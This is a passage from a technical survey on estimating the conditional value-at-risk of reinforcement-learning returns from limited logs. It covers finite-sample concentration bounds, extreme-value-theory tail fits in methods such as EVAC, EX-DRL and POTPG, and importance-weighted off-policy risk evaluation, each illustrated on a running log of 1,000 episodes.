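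Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper limit on C is always tighter than Brown's, but neither lower limit is always tighter. On success/failure returns at 95% confidence, Brown's lower limit is tighter when α is below about 7%. With 10,000 episodes and α = 1%, Brown's limit subtracts 0.45 from the sample estimate, while Thomas and Learned-Miller's DKW-based limit is still 0. Pariente and Indelman describe the DKW-based bounds as tighter without this qualification, and so does *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which concerns planning when the agent cannot fully observe the state.

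According to Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, Wang and Gao's 2010 analysis repaired the poor dependence on α in Brown's upper limit, though it still needs a known range. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, refined Wang and Gao's result using Bernstein's inequality. For returns between 0 and 1, their version is

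P(|Ĉ − C| ≥ t) ≤ 6 exp(−4αn t² / (10 + 3.2t))

The bound depends on the number of episodes n only through the product αn, the effective sample size, and it covers both overestimates and underestimates of CVaR. On the running log, the bound on the error is 1.30.

Mhammedi and his co-authors instead turn CVaR into an ordinary mean. They give every episode in the true worst fraction α a weight of 1/α and every other episode a weight of 0, so the mean of the weighted losses is exactly the CVaR of the loss. These weights depend on the unknown quantile, but they appear only in the proof, so an analyst never has to compute them. A log of 1,000 episodes contains ten from the true worst 1% on average, but the number varies with a standard deviation of about three. The logged weights therefore may not average exactly 1, and the bound needs an extra term to allow for this.

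Let D = 1 − C be the average loss in the tail, D̂ its plug-in estimate, and ℓ = ln(1/δ)/(αn). For returns between 0 and 1, Mhammedi and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

D ≤ D̂ + max(√(12Dℓ/5), 3ℓ) + D · (√(ℓ/2) + ℓ/3)

The unknown D appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it. This form is useful because the allowance shrinks when the tail loss is small. For a long log with no failures, the resulting upper bound on D is about 11/(αn) at 95% confidence. The exact count gives 3/(αn), so the bound has the right rate and a constant less than four times as large as necessary.

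The table shows how much data each method needs to rule out a 1% CVaR of 0 at 95% confidence, assuming the observed failure rate stays at 0.5% as the log grows.

| Method | What it requires of the returns | Growth in episodes as α shrinks | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial count | Only 0 or 1 | 1/α | 1,200 |
| Kagrecha and colleagues | Known best and worst | 1/α | 5,600 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | Known best and worst | 1/α | 8,000 |
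| Brown | Known best and worst, continuous | 1/α | 8,200 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | Known worst | 1/α² | 60,000 |

*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* shows that when a learner uses CVaR to choose among a finite set of candidates, an effective sample size of αn is the best possible up to constants. Better proofs could therefore reduce the constants, but not the dependence on αn.

### Returns without a known floor

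Some returns, such as a sum of penalties over an episode of unlimited length, have no natural minimum. A confidence bound can then use an assumption about how quickly the tail decays instead of a minimum. A common assumption is that returns are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated scale σ. The weaker sub-exponential assumption allows tails that decay as slowly as those of an exponential distribution.

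*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to treat these cases, but its result is of little help with safety because it only limits how far the estimate can overstate a loss. For returns, this means it limits how far Ĉ can fall below C, so the estimate can still be too optimistic. The constants also depend on the density of returns near the low quantile, which cannot be determined from a sparse log.

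The 2018 version has a more basic problem. Its sub-Gaussian bound requires σ to be smaller than the distance from the mean to the low quantile, divided by √(2 ln(1/α)). For a normal distribution with α = 1%, σ would have to be below 0.77σ, which is impossible. No other sub-Gaussian distribution can meet the condition either, because it contradicts the standard limit on their tail probabilities. The condition for sub-exponential returns has the same flaw. A follow-up, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019), covers both light and heavy tails, but Prashanth and Bhat note that its bounds still involve quantities that depend on the unknown distribution. Their own Wasserstein approach avoids this, with somewhat worse constants.

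Mhammedi and colleagues bound optimistic errors for sub-Gaussian returns, with explicit constants. Their main term is proportional to σ/(α√n), so the number of episodes needed again grows as 1/α². For the 1% CVaR of 1,000 normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1, this term alone is about 9 at 95% confidence, although the standard deviation of the estimate is only 0.145. They conjecture that a better proof would move α inside the square root.

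For heavy-tailed returns, Kagrecha and colleagues clip each return to [−B, B] before computing the CVaR. This introduces a bias but limits the effect of any single return. To choose B, the analyst needs an upper bound on some moment of the returns, such as the average squared return. If that average is at most 1 and the aim is an error below 0.5 in the 1% CVaR, B has to be about 400, and the guarantee then requires about 15 billion episodes. A bound on a higher moment would greatly reduce the number of episodes, but the analyst would have to estimate that bound from the same few extreme returns or assume it.

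### The second-order error

The large constants raise the question of how accurate the plug-in estimate really is, as opposed to what someone can prove about it. The usual large-sample answer is an error of about σ/√n, where σ² is now the variance of the shortfall divided by α². Bartl and Eckstein show that for finite samples this is incomplete, even when returns are bounded. The typical error is of order

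σ/√n + L/n

where L is the steepest slope of the quantile function near α, which is large where returns are sparse.

The second term comes from error in the estimated quantile. The share of logged returns below the true quantile differs from α by about √(α/n), which moves the estimated quantile by about L√(α/n). This misclassifies only the episodes between the true and estimated quantiles, which are also a share of about √(α/n). Multiplying the quantile error by this share and dividing by α gives L/n.

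In one of Bartl and Eckstein's examples, this term accounts for all of the error. Exactly a fraction α of episodes have the worst possible return, a few have slightly better returns, and the rest all have the same higher return. All outcomes in the true tail are equal, so σ is 0 and the usual formula gives an error of 0. But some logs contain too few of the worst returns, so their tail average includes better ones.

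Bartl and Eckstein computed σ and the slope at α for several standard distributions. For α = 1% and 1,000 episodes, their values imply:

| Distribution | Slope at α | σ | σ/√n | Slope/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.5 | 4.59 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Exponential | 100 | 14.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 91.7 | 17.2 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Lognormal | 384 | 82.0 | 2.59 | 0.38 |

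These distributions describe losses, so their long upper tails correspond to long lower tails of returns. The second term is smaller in every row but not negligible. For the normal distribution, the two terms would be equal at about 67 episodes, or about nine with a 10% tail, ignoring the constants in front of them.

The usual formula can also be badly wrong about the probability of large errors. If the estimate were normally distributed, the probability of missing by a given amount would fall exponentially as n grows. Bartl and Eckstein prove that it falls more slowly for Pareto losses, where the probability of a loss above x falls only as x^(−λ). The plug-in estimate divides the sum of the tail losses by αn, so a single loss above αnt pushes it above t. The probability that a given episode has such a loss is proportional to n^(−λ). Any of the n episodes could have one, so the probability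 of a large error cannot fall faster than n^(−(λ−1)).

With λ = 2.2, ten times as much data reduces that probability by a factor of only about 16. For returns, the error is an estimate far below the true value, which makes a policy look more dangerous than it is. This is safer than overestimating, but a single episode can still lead a learner to reject a good policy.

### What the block estimator needs

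Bartl and Eckstein restore exponential confidence by clipping the plug-in estimate to the middle of the block estimates. Each block is large enough for its own CVaR estimate to be accurate with probability at least 90%, which requires only a finite variance. An extreme loss spoils only the estimate from its own block. The middle of the block estimates is inaccurate only if at least 30% of the block estimates are inaccurate, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

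For the clipped estimate S, the guarantee is

P(|S − C| ≥ εσ + 10Lε²) ≤ exp(−nε²/700)

provided that ε is below √α/6 and n is at least 140/ε². In this formula, ε is an accuracy that the analyst chooses, not the width of the DKW band, and L is the steepest slope between the levels α/2 and 2α. No estimator can do fundamentally better. Bartl and Eckstein construct two distributions with clearly different CVaRs that produce identical logs with probability at least exp(−nε²), and on such a log any estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

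Clipping prevented most of the large errors in a simulation with Pareto losses (λ = 2.2). Each sample formed 13 blocks of 250 losses, so a 10% tail contained 25 losses per block. The true CVaR was about 5.2. The highest of the million plug-in estimates was 98.98, while the highest clipped estimate was 7.83. For normally distributed losses, clipping made little difference, but using the median of the blocks on its own introduced a visible bias. Bartl and Eckstein expect similar results for α = 1% with ten times as much data, or 32,500 episodes.

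The theorem requires far more episodes than the simulation. Even at the minimum of 504,000 episodes for a 1% tail, its bound on the failure probability is exp(−0.2), or 82%. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 7.5 million episodes, in blocks of at least 39,600. For normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1, the error bound would then be about 0.27, while the plug-in estimate from the same data would have a standard deviation of about 0.002. The simulation suggests that the constants could be much better, but the current theorem cannot guarantee the accuracy of an estimate from a log of realistic size.

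We also cannot tell from the running log whether the theorem's guarantee applies. The guarantee requires a finite L, so the quantile function must not jump between the 0.5% and 2% levels. With success/failure returns, the function jumps at the failure rate, and the exact confidence interval for that rate, 0.16% to 1.16%, includes values on both sides of 0.5%.

We can still compute the estimator on this log, for example with ten blocks of 100 episodes and the same clipping levels as in the simulation. A block has an estimated CVaR of 0 if it contains any failure and 1 otherwise. If the five failures fall in five different blocks, the final estimate remains 0.5. If they fall in four blocks, clipping raises it to 0.6. If they fall in three or fewer, it becomes 1, the same as for a log with no failures. When the episodes are in random order, the failures fall in three or fewer blocks about 19%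 of the time. The estimator treats a cluster of failures as outliers, but with so few failures, a cluster can easily arise by chance.

Failures also tend to cluster when bad weather or heavy traffic persists from one run to the next, and all the bounds for independent episodes then give too strong a guarantee. Bartl and Eckstein extend their method to such data by using only every second block, which leaves gaps long enough for the dependence to fade. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) also handles dependent, heavy-tailed data, but uses the blocks earlier, taking the median of their average shortfalls at each threshold b before searching for the best b. The error in the shortfall still has to be divided by α.

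With 250 observations and a 1% tail, only two or three data points lie in the tail, and Bartl and Eckstein write that purely nonparametric estimators "must fail" in this case. For samples of this size, they suggest estimates that assume a particular shape for the tail, used either alone or within each block.

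## Extrapolating past the worst logged outcome with extreme value theory

When too few episodes lie in the tail, an analyst can assume a shape for the tail and use milder bad episodes to estimate it. The usual shape comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst chooses a threshold u among the poor but not extreme returns and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which returns fall below u. The analyst then calculates the low quantile and the CVaR from the fitted distribution.

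### The generalized Pareto tail

If a return Z is below u, its shortfall is u − Z. The generalized Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and gives

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which the probability falls only as a power of y. With a negative ξ, no shortfall can exceed σ/|ξ|, so returns have a floor. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean shortfall is infinite, and the CVaR is infinitely bad.

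The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem justifies this choice. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the shortfalls approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u moves towards the worst possible return. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, note that the class includes all common continuous distributions, such as the uniform, normal and exponential. However, the theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee a good fit at any particular threshold.

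Suppose k of the n logged returns lie below u. The estimated probability of a shortfall above y is then k/n times the expression above. Setting it equal to α and solving for y gives the low quantile. With s = k/(nα),

low quantile = u − (σ/ξ) · (s^ξ − 1)

Beyond any shortfall y, the remaining shortfall again has a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξy. Its mean is (σ + ξy)/(1 − ξ). Subtracting that mean from the low quantile gives

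CVaR = u − σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Both formulas apply only if more than a fraction α of returns lie below u.

### An example with 20 bad episodes

The running log can't be used to estimate the tail's shape because its five failures all have return 0. Any threshold between 0 and 1 therefore produces five equal shortfalls.

Suppose instead that 1,000 episodes have graded returns, and that 20 of them fall below a threshold of 0 by these amounts:

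1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 18, 22, 27, 36, 61

Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, gives ξ ≈ 0.16 and σ ≈ 10.7. For α = 0.1%, s = 0.02/0.001 = 20, and the CVaR is about −62. The table repeats the calculation for other tail levels. The standard errors use a large-sample formula from *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021).

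| Tail level | Plug-in CVaR | Fitted low quantile | Fitted CVaR | Standard error of fitted CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −22 | −8 | −22 | 7 |
| 0.1% | −61 | −41 | −62 | 31 |
| 0.01% | −61 | −89 | −119 | 99 |

At the 1% level, the fitted curve and the plug-in method give the same estimate, with about the same standard error. At the 0.01% level, only the fitted curve can give an estimate below the worst logged return, −61, but the standard error of that estimate is almost as large as the estimate itself.

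Most of this uncertainty comes from the shape parameter ξ. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, here 1.16/√20 ≈ 0.26, so an approximate 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.35 to 0.67. We therefore can't tell from the log whether returns have a floor or a heavy tail. Fixing ξ at 0 and refitting the scale gives a 0.01% CVaR of −80, and fixing it at 0.4 gives about −290. Both values of ξ are within one standard error of the estimate. Reducing that standard error to 0.1 would take about 135 bad episodes, or 6,700 episodes in total at the same rate.

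### Choosing the threshold

Raising the return threshold would include more episodes. With 200 shortfalls instead of 20, the standard error of the shape parameter would fall to about 0.08. But those 200 would be the worst fifth of the log, and the spread among nearly ordinary episodes may be a poor guide to the extremes. A lower threshold makes the generalized Pareto approximation more credible but leaves fewer episodes for fitting it.

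Troop and colleagues automate the choice of threshold with a procedure by Bader and co-authors. They test how well the distribution fits at a series of candidate thresholds, 50 in their experiments, and a stopping rule then picks one that the tests do not reject. They also discard any threshold with an estimated shape ξ above 0.9, because the CVaR formula divides by 1 − ξ and can give very large values as ξ approaches 1. With only 20 shortfalls, passing the fit test is weak evidence for the distribution, since few samples of that size could rule it out.

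In their 2019 simulations, each run drew up to 5,000 costs one at a time and estimated the 0.1% CVaR after each draw. For most of the distributions they tried, the fitted estimate was less accurate than the sample average until later in the run. It was closer to the truth in more than half of the runs before it had the lower root-mean-square error, which suggests that it made some very large errors while data were scarce. This is a serious drawback for offline learning, because a small log may not contain enough data for the fitted estimate to become the better one.

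### Correcting the bias

The 2021 paper addresses two errors that arise when the threshold is not extreme enough. The true tail differs from a generalized Pareto distribution, and the same mismatch also biases the estimates of ξ and σ. The correction depends on two further quantities. A measures how far the tail at the chosen threshold still is from its limiting form, and ρ, which is zero or negative, describes how quickly that gap closes at more extreme thresholds. In large samples,

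bias in ξ ≈ A · (1 + ξ) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + ξ − ρ)]

For example, with ξ = 0.16 and ρ = −1, an A of 0.3 makes the estimated shape about 0.08 too high. Troop and colleagues estimate A and ρ from the data, usually with many more observations for ρ than for the fit. They correct the shape and scale, recompute the CVaR, and subtract an estimate of the remaining approximation error.

They compared this estimator with the sample average and the uncorrected fit on 15 heavy-tailed distributions at a tail level of 0.2%. They drew 1,000 samples of up to 50,000 losses from each distribution. The corrected estimator had the lowest root-mean-square error except in a few cases with 5,000 observations, the smallest sample size tested. The sample average sometimes had less bias, but its variance was usually much higher. The uncorrected fit did worst when ρ was close to zero, and the correction helped most there.

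In most cases, the corrected estimator's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true CVaR nearly 95% of the time. For one distribution with ρ near zero, they did so only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 observations. The selected thresholds left between 4% and 20% of the data in the tail on average, so even a sample of 5,000 would supply roughly 200 to 1,000 shortfalls. These results therefore provide little support for using the correction on 20 shortfalls, from which A and ρ would be very hard to estimate.

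The case for the method is strongest when the tail is very heavy. If ξ is 0.5 or more, the variance of returns is infinite and the plug-in CVaR has no ordinary standard error, but the fitted estimate still has one as long as ξ is below 1.

### Critics with a fitted tail

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attaches a generalized Pareto tail to a quantile critic. The method, EVAC, keeps the critic's quantiles for the best 96% of returns and replaces those for the worst 4% with the fitted tail. Neural networks predict the tail's shape and scale for each state-action pair. The bootstrapped training targets then include random draws from the tail.

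EVAC fits the curve to the critic's predicted quantiles rather than to observed returns. This can smooth erratic predictions, but if those predictions don't reflect a type of failure, the fitted tail won't either.

The paper also argues that the fitted tail reduces the variance of quantile estimates. For the 1% quantile and a 4% tail, its formulas imply a 33-fold reduction, but they assume as many samples from the tail as from the whole distribution. Only 4% of observed returns fall in the tail, and correcting for this lowers the reduction to a factor of 1.32. The remaining reduction arises because the calculation treats the threshold quantile as known.

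The experiments used simulated robots that received occasional large penalties for risky behaviour. In one task, a running robot had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 at each step above a speed limit. The EVAC agents exceeded the limit in 2.87% of steps, compared with 16.55% to 41.3% for three other risk-averse methods. The gaps were similar in two other robot tasks, and the EVAC agents avoided the hazard completely in a navigation task.

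The gains depended heavily on the threshold. Enlarging the fitted tail from 4% to 10% raised the share of steps above the speed limit to 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across agents. The paper attributes this to a worse approximation. Yet the reported CVaR was higher with the larger tail, so the critic's estimate of risk fell even though the agents exceeded the speed limit more often.

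*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to option hedging, in which a trader takes offsetting positions to limit losses. It replaces the worst 5% of the critic's distribution with a tail fitted, as in EVAC, to the critic's own quantiles. Its network restricts the tail's shape parameter to between 0 and 1, so it always produces a heavy tail, whether or not the data support one.

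In 5,000 simulated test scenarios with high price volatility, an agent trained to improve the 1% quantile achieved −12.66, compared with −14.47 for the same method without the fitted tail. At low and medium volatility, the two performed about the same.

Part of the gain may come from extra pessimism. The published training loss averages the errors on tail samples and on all other samples separately, then adds the two averages, so the worst 5% of outcomes receive half of the total weight. A critic trained exactly this way would place its 1% quantile near the target distribution's 0.1% quantile. This could make the trader more cautious without improving the tail estimate.

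### Policy gradients with a fitted tail

A policy gradient method directly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that improves an objective. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses a fitted CVaR as the objective. Unlike the two critics, its algorithm, POTPG, fits the tail to complete episode outcomes. At every iteration, POTPG simulates n episodes under the current policy, selects a threshold and computes the CVaR. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates again with the same random seed and threshold, and estimates the gradient from the difference in CVaR.

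The first test of POTPG used losses that followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly. With 2,000 losses per iteration and a tail level of 0.2%, the sample average relied on only four observations. POTPG approached the best policy faster than the sample average did, especially when the tail was heavy. However, the test excluded the method's main risk, which is that the tail doesn't have the shape POTPG assumes.

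In a hedging task with a tail level of 0.1%, the tail was not guaranteed to have the shape that POTPG assumes. POTPG again had much smaller errors than the sample average, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated paths per iteration than with 10,000. Neither method converged fully to the best policy, which Davar and colleagues attribute to bias in finite samples.

Each iteration drew a thousand new paths for the current policy and another thousand for the altered one, so each run of 500 iterations simulated a million paths, far more than a small log would contain.

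POTPG needs an extra batch for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this limit by differentiating the fitted CVaR directly. They estimate the tail from the mean m and variance v of the shortfalls:

ξ = ½ · (1 − m²/v),  σ = m(1 − ξ)

These formulas always give a shape below 0.5, however heavy the true tail is. The algorithm sets negative estimates to 0 and uses the ordinary sample CVaR if no threshold passes the tests.

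One experiment trained two neural networks to hedge an option whose price could jump suddenly, one with the fitted 0.1% CVaR and one with the sample CVaR. On 100,000 ordinary test paths, both had a mean hedging error of −1.31, where a positive error is a loss. On 3,000 paths selected for option payoffs in the top 0.1%, the mean error was 10.03 with the fitted CVaR and 17.49 with the sample CVaR. The largest errors were 84.36 and 114.27, respectively.

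Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that results on the selected paths do not show an equal reduction in overall risk. The two methods had similar 0.1% CVaR on validation data after about 20 training passes. The advantage on extreme paths persisted when they reduced the training set from 400,000 paths to 50,000. Even the smaller set contained far more extreme events than the logs considered here. With one jump every ten years on average and a quarter-year horizon, it would contain about 1,200 paths with a jump.

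EVAC, EX-DRL and both policy gradient methods could sample freely from a simulator, and none was trained on a fixed log. Davar and his co-authors mention that POTPG could use offline data but did not test this. Using offline data is plausible in hedging, where past prices can be reused for a new policy if the trader is too small to move the market. But a robot's actions change what happens next, so its old episodes do not show what a new policy would have experienced. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on the generalized Pareto tail.

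### When the fit extrapolates the wrong tail

Rewards in reinforcement learning are often bounded, and an episode of limited length then has a worst possible return. When returns have such a floor, the shape parameter of their lower tail cannot be positive. The 2021 bias correction assumes a positive shape, EX-DRL enforces one, and the 2026 policy gradient rules out negative shapes. If returns in the example with 20 bad episodes could never fall below −80, the fitted 0.01% CVaR of −119 would be impossible. An analyst who knows the floor can cut the fitted curve off there, but the probabilities just above it may still be wrong.

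A more dangerous error occurs when severe failures have a different cause from mild ones. Suppose the 20 bad episodes are late deliveries by a robot, and one episode in 2,000 ends in a collision with a return of −1,000. Most logs of 1,000 episodes would contain no collision. The fitted 0.1% CVaR would be −62, while the true value would be about −540, because collisions make up half of that tail. Under the fitted curve, the chance of a return below −1,000 is less than one in a billion. The standard error doesn't reflect this problem, because it is calculated as if delays and collisions belonged to the same smooth tail.

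The fit is still poor when the log includes a collision. If we add one collision to the 20 delays, the shape estimated from the mean and variance rises from 0.11 to 0.46. The estimated 0.01% CVaR becomes about −1,450, although no return can be worse than −1,000. The fitted curve now also predicts intermediate returns, such as −300, that neither delays nor collisions produce.

The robot experiments with EVAC only partly test this weakness. Each penalty had a fixed size, but one episode could contain many penalties, so the total return varied more smoothly than it would if it depended on a single crash. In a variant where the penalty size varied continuously, EVAC's running agents still broke the speed limit least often, in 0.87% of steps, but they had the lowest reported CVaR of the four methods.

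Extrapolation is more credible when mild and severe failures share a mechanism, such as braking slightly late or much too late. When severe failures have a separate mechanism, the number of logged episodes without one is more informative than the severity of the mild failures. If a log of 1,000 episodes contains no collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate is still 0.3%. At that rate, collisions would fill the entire 0.1% tail and the CVaR would be −1,000.

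## Judging a new policy from another policy's log

So far, we have assumed that the policy being evaluated also produced the log. In practice, an operator often wants to know how a new policy would perform before running it. The old policy's log contains too many of some kinds of episode and too few of others, so its failure rate may not match the new policy's. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's results from this log. One method reweights the logged episodes to represent the new policy, and another learns the new policy's return distribution from single transitions.

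### Importance weights

Suppose the behaviour policy takes the standard action 75% of the time, and the target policy takes it 90% of the time. The standard action is then 1.2 times as likely under the target policy, and the alternative is 0.4 times as likely (10% instead of 25%). The importance weight w of an episode is the product of these ratios over all its steps. It equals the probability of the episode under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, because the probabilities of next states and rewards are the same under both policies and cancel out. Calculating w doesn't require a model of the environment, but the log must record how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action.

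For any quantity X that depends on the episode, the average of wX over the behaviour policy's episodes equals the average of X over the target policy's episodes. The classical method takes X to be the return Z, which gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's mean return. The weighted returns wZ generally don't have the same distribution as the target policy's returns, however, so their low quantile is not a valid estimate of the target policy's low quantile.

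In the running log, for example, a failure has return 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any weight. The weighted returns therefore contain five zeros in 1,000 for any target policy that could have produced all the logged episodes, however often that policy fails. A success with a weight of 38 becomes a return of 38, which no episode can have.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, put the weights on the distribution function instead. For a threshold z, let X be 1 if the return is z or lower and 0 otherwise. The average of X under the target policy is then the probability of a return of z or lower, and the weighted estimate is

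F̂(z) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1{Zᵢ ≤ z}

The sum runs over the n logged episodes, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased at every z, and the whole curve converges to the true one as the log grows. The low quantile and the CVaR are computed from the curve as before, and both can still be biased. The weighted CVaR is too optimistic on average, by the same convexity argument as for the plug-in CVaR.

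The CVaR formula in the paper needs care with sparse data. It adds up the weighted returns at or below the estimated quantile and divides by α. On the running log, with every weight equal to 1, the quantile is 1, so the formula includes all 995 successes and gives a CVaR of 99.5. Even when all returns differ, one heavily weighted episode can hold more probability than the whole tail. The formula with a maximum over b again takes care of the splitting:

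CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/(αn)) · Σ wᵢ (b − Zᵢ)⁺ }

### Five failures with different weights

Suppose each episode in the running log has 20 steps, and at every step the behaviour policy chooses the standard action with probability 75% and the target policy with probability 90%. An episode with 20 standard actions has a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The behaviour policy produces about three of these per 1,000 episodes, while the target policy would produce about 120. Each use of the alternative action divides the weight by three, so a typical logged episode, with five alternatives, has a weight of 0.16.

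The estimated CVaR now depends on which episodes failed. In the table, four of the five failures are typical episodes, and the number of alternatives in the fifth varies.

| Alternatives in the fifth failure | Its weight | Estimated failure rate | Estimated 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.08% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.21% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.49% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 1.34% | 0 |
| 0 | 38.3 | 3.90% | 0 |

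In the last row, one failure adds 3.8 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, almost four times the 1% of probability in the tail. That failure alone determines the tail estimate, even though the log contains five failures in 1,000 episodes.

The noise in this estimate depends specifically on the weights of the failures. Let p be the target policy's failure rate and w_F the average weight of the failures that the target policy would produce. The variance of the estimated failure rate is approximately p·w_F/n, compared with p/n for a log from the target policy. If failures are equally likely in all kinds of episode, w_F equals the average squared weight in the log, which in this example is 1.12²⁰ = 9.6. For p = 0.5%, the standard deviation of the estimated CVaR (before cutting it off at 0) rises from 0.22 to 0.69. The effective sample size falls from αn to αn/w_F, so the ten tail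 episodes give about as much information as one from the target policy's own log.

The weights can also make the estimate of a rare risk more precise. If the behaviour policy is somewhat worse than the target policy and fails more often in the same ways, its failures have weights below 1. With a w_F of 0.16, the standard deviation would be about 0.09, less than half of what the target policy's own log would give.

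The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the target policy takes a shortcut in 10% of episodes, the behaviour policy takes it in 0.1%, and one shortcut in ten ends in failure. If the policies are otherwise the same and nothing else fails, the target policy has a failure rate of 1% and a CVaR of 0. But about 90% of logs with 1,000 episodes contain no failure, and their estimated CVaR is 1. In most of the others, a single failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimated failure rate to 10%, so the estimated rate is badly wrong in almost every log even though it averages 1% across logs.

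The average weight can sometimes show that the log is missing episodes the target policy would produce. It should be 1 in expectation, but it is only 0.9 in a log with no shortcuts, because a tenth of the target policy's episodes have no counterpart in it. If the behaviour policy never takes the shortcut, more data will not help. Chandak and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the behaviour policy gives at least some minimum probability to every action the target policy may take.

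### A band for every risk measure at once

Each weighted episode raises the estimated curve by w/n instead of 1/n, and the steps need not add up to 1, so the DKW inequality, which gave a band around an unweighted distribution, does not apply directly. Chandak and colleagues instead build their band from separate confidence intervals at several chosen returns, called key points. At a key point κ, F̂(κ) is the ordinary average of the values w·1{Z ≤ κ}, so any confidence interval for a mean gives limits on the true probability of a return of at most κ. They divide the total permitted error probability, for example 5%, among the key points.

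Because the distribution function can't decrease, a lower limit at one key point also holds at every higher return, and an upper limit at every lower return. Together these limits form a band. As with the DKW band, the worst and best distributions inside it give the limits on a risk measure. Because one band produces all the limits, they hold simultaneously for the mean, the variance, every quantile and the CVaR.

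On the running log, a single key point at 0 is enough. Ruling out a 1% CVaR of 0 again requires an upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, and large weights make that difficult. Bernstein's inequality includes a term proportional to the largest possible value. With a largest weight of 38 and 1,000 episodes, that term alone adds 7.7 percentage points to the limit at 95% confidence. Chandak and colleagues use an interval by Thomas and co-authors that works better with heavy-tailed weights. They also offer approximate limits from resampling, which are much tighter but have no guarantee.

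The tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a navigation task in which the agent saw only part of the state. With about 95,000 samples, the estimated curves closely followed the true ones. The guaranteed limits on the mean were competitive with those from a method designed only for the mean, and the limits on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as a specialised method. The limits on CVaR and variance narrowed more slowly than those on the median because CVaR and variance depend more on the tails.

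The band can also allow for a difference between the logged environment and the new one. If the two distribution functions differ by at most ε at any return, widening the band by ε keeps it valid. However, the lower limit on CVaR is again uninformative unless ε is below α. When the environment changes gradually, the method forecasts each key point from its trend over past episodes. In a simulated recommender system with 1,000 past episodes, the ordinary band missed the future distribution when users' interests shifted quickly. The forecast band was more accurate but wider.

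### How the error grows with the weights and the horizon

Chandak and colleagues did not show how quickly the whole weighted curve converges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, supplied a rate for problems with one step, in which the agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. They clip the estimated curve so that it never exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, its largest error at any reward is then at most

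4 w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2 √(2 w₂ ln(4/δ)/n)

where w_max is the largest weight and w₂ the average squared weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of ε in the curve changes the CVaR by at most ε/α. Guaranteeing a 1% CVaR to within 0.5 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 1.4 million episodes, multiplied by w₂. There is no such guarantee for the low quantile, because it can jump. Clipping makes the curve a valid distribution function, but it only acts near the top and leaves a 1% tail as it was.

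Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n is an alternative to clipping. It also keeps the curve from exceeding 1, but it introduces some bias. The warning in the shortcut example would no longer be visible, because the rescaled weights always average 1.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to episodes with many steps. The main term in the error is proportional to √(E[w²]/n), where E[w²] is the average squared weight of a whole episode. The paper also proved a minimax lower bound, a limit on how well any estimator can do in the worst environment. For large enough n, this bound has the same form as the main error term, so no other method can improve on the weighted curve by more than a constant factor in every environment.

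The trouble is how fast E[w²] grows with the length of an episode. With the 75% and 90% policies, each step multiplies it by 1.12:

| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | 1,000 episodes are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 | 104 |
| 50 | 289 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 84,000 | 0.01 |

The policies differ by only 15 percentage points at each step. If the target policy always takes the standard action, any episode with an alternative action has a weight of zero. In the log of 20-step episodes, that leaves only about three of the 1,000 episodes.

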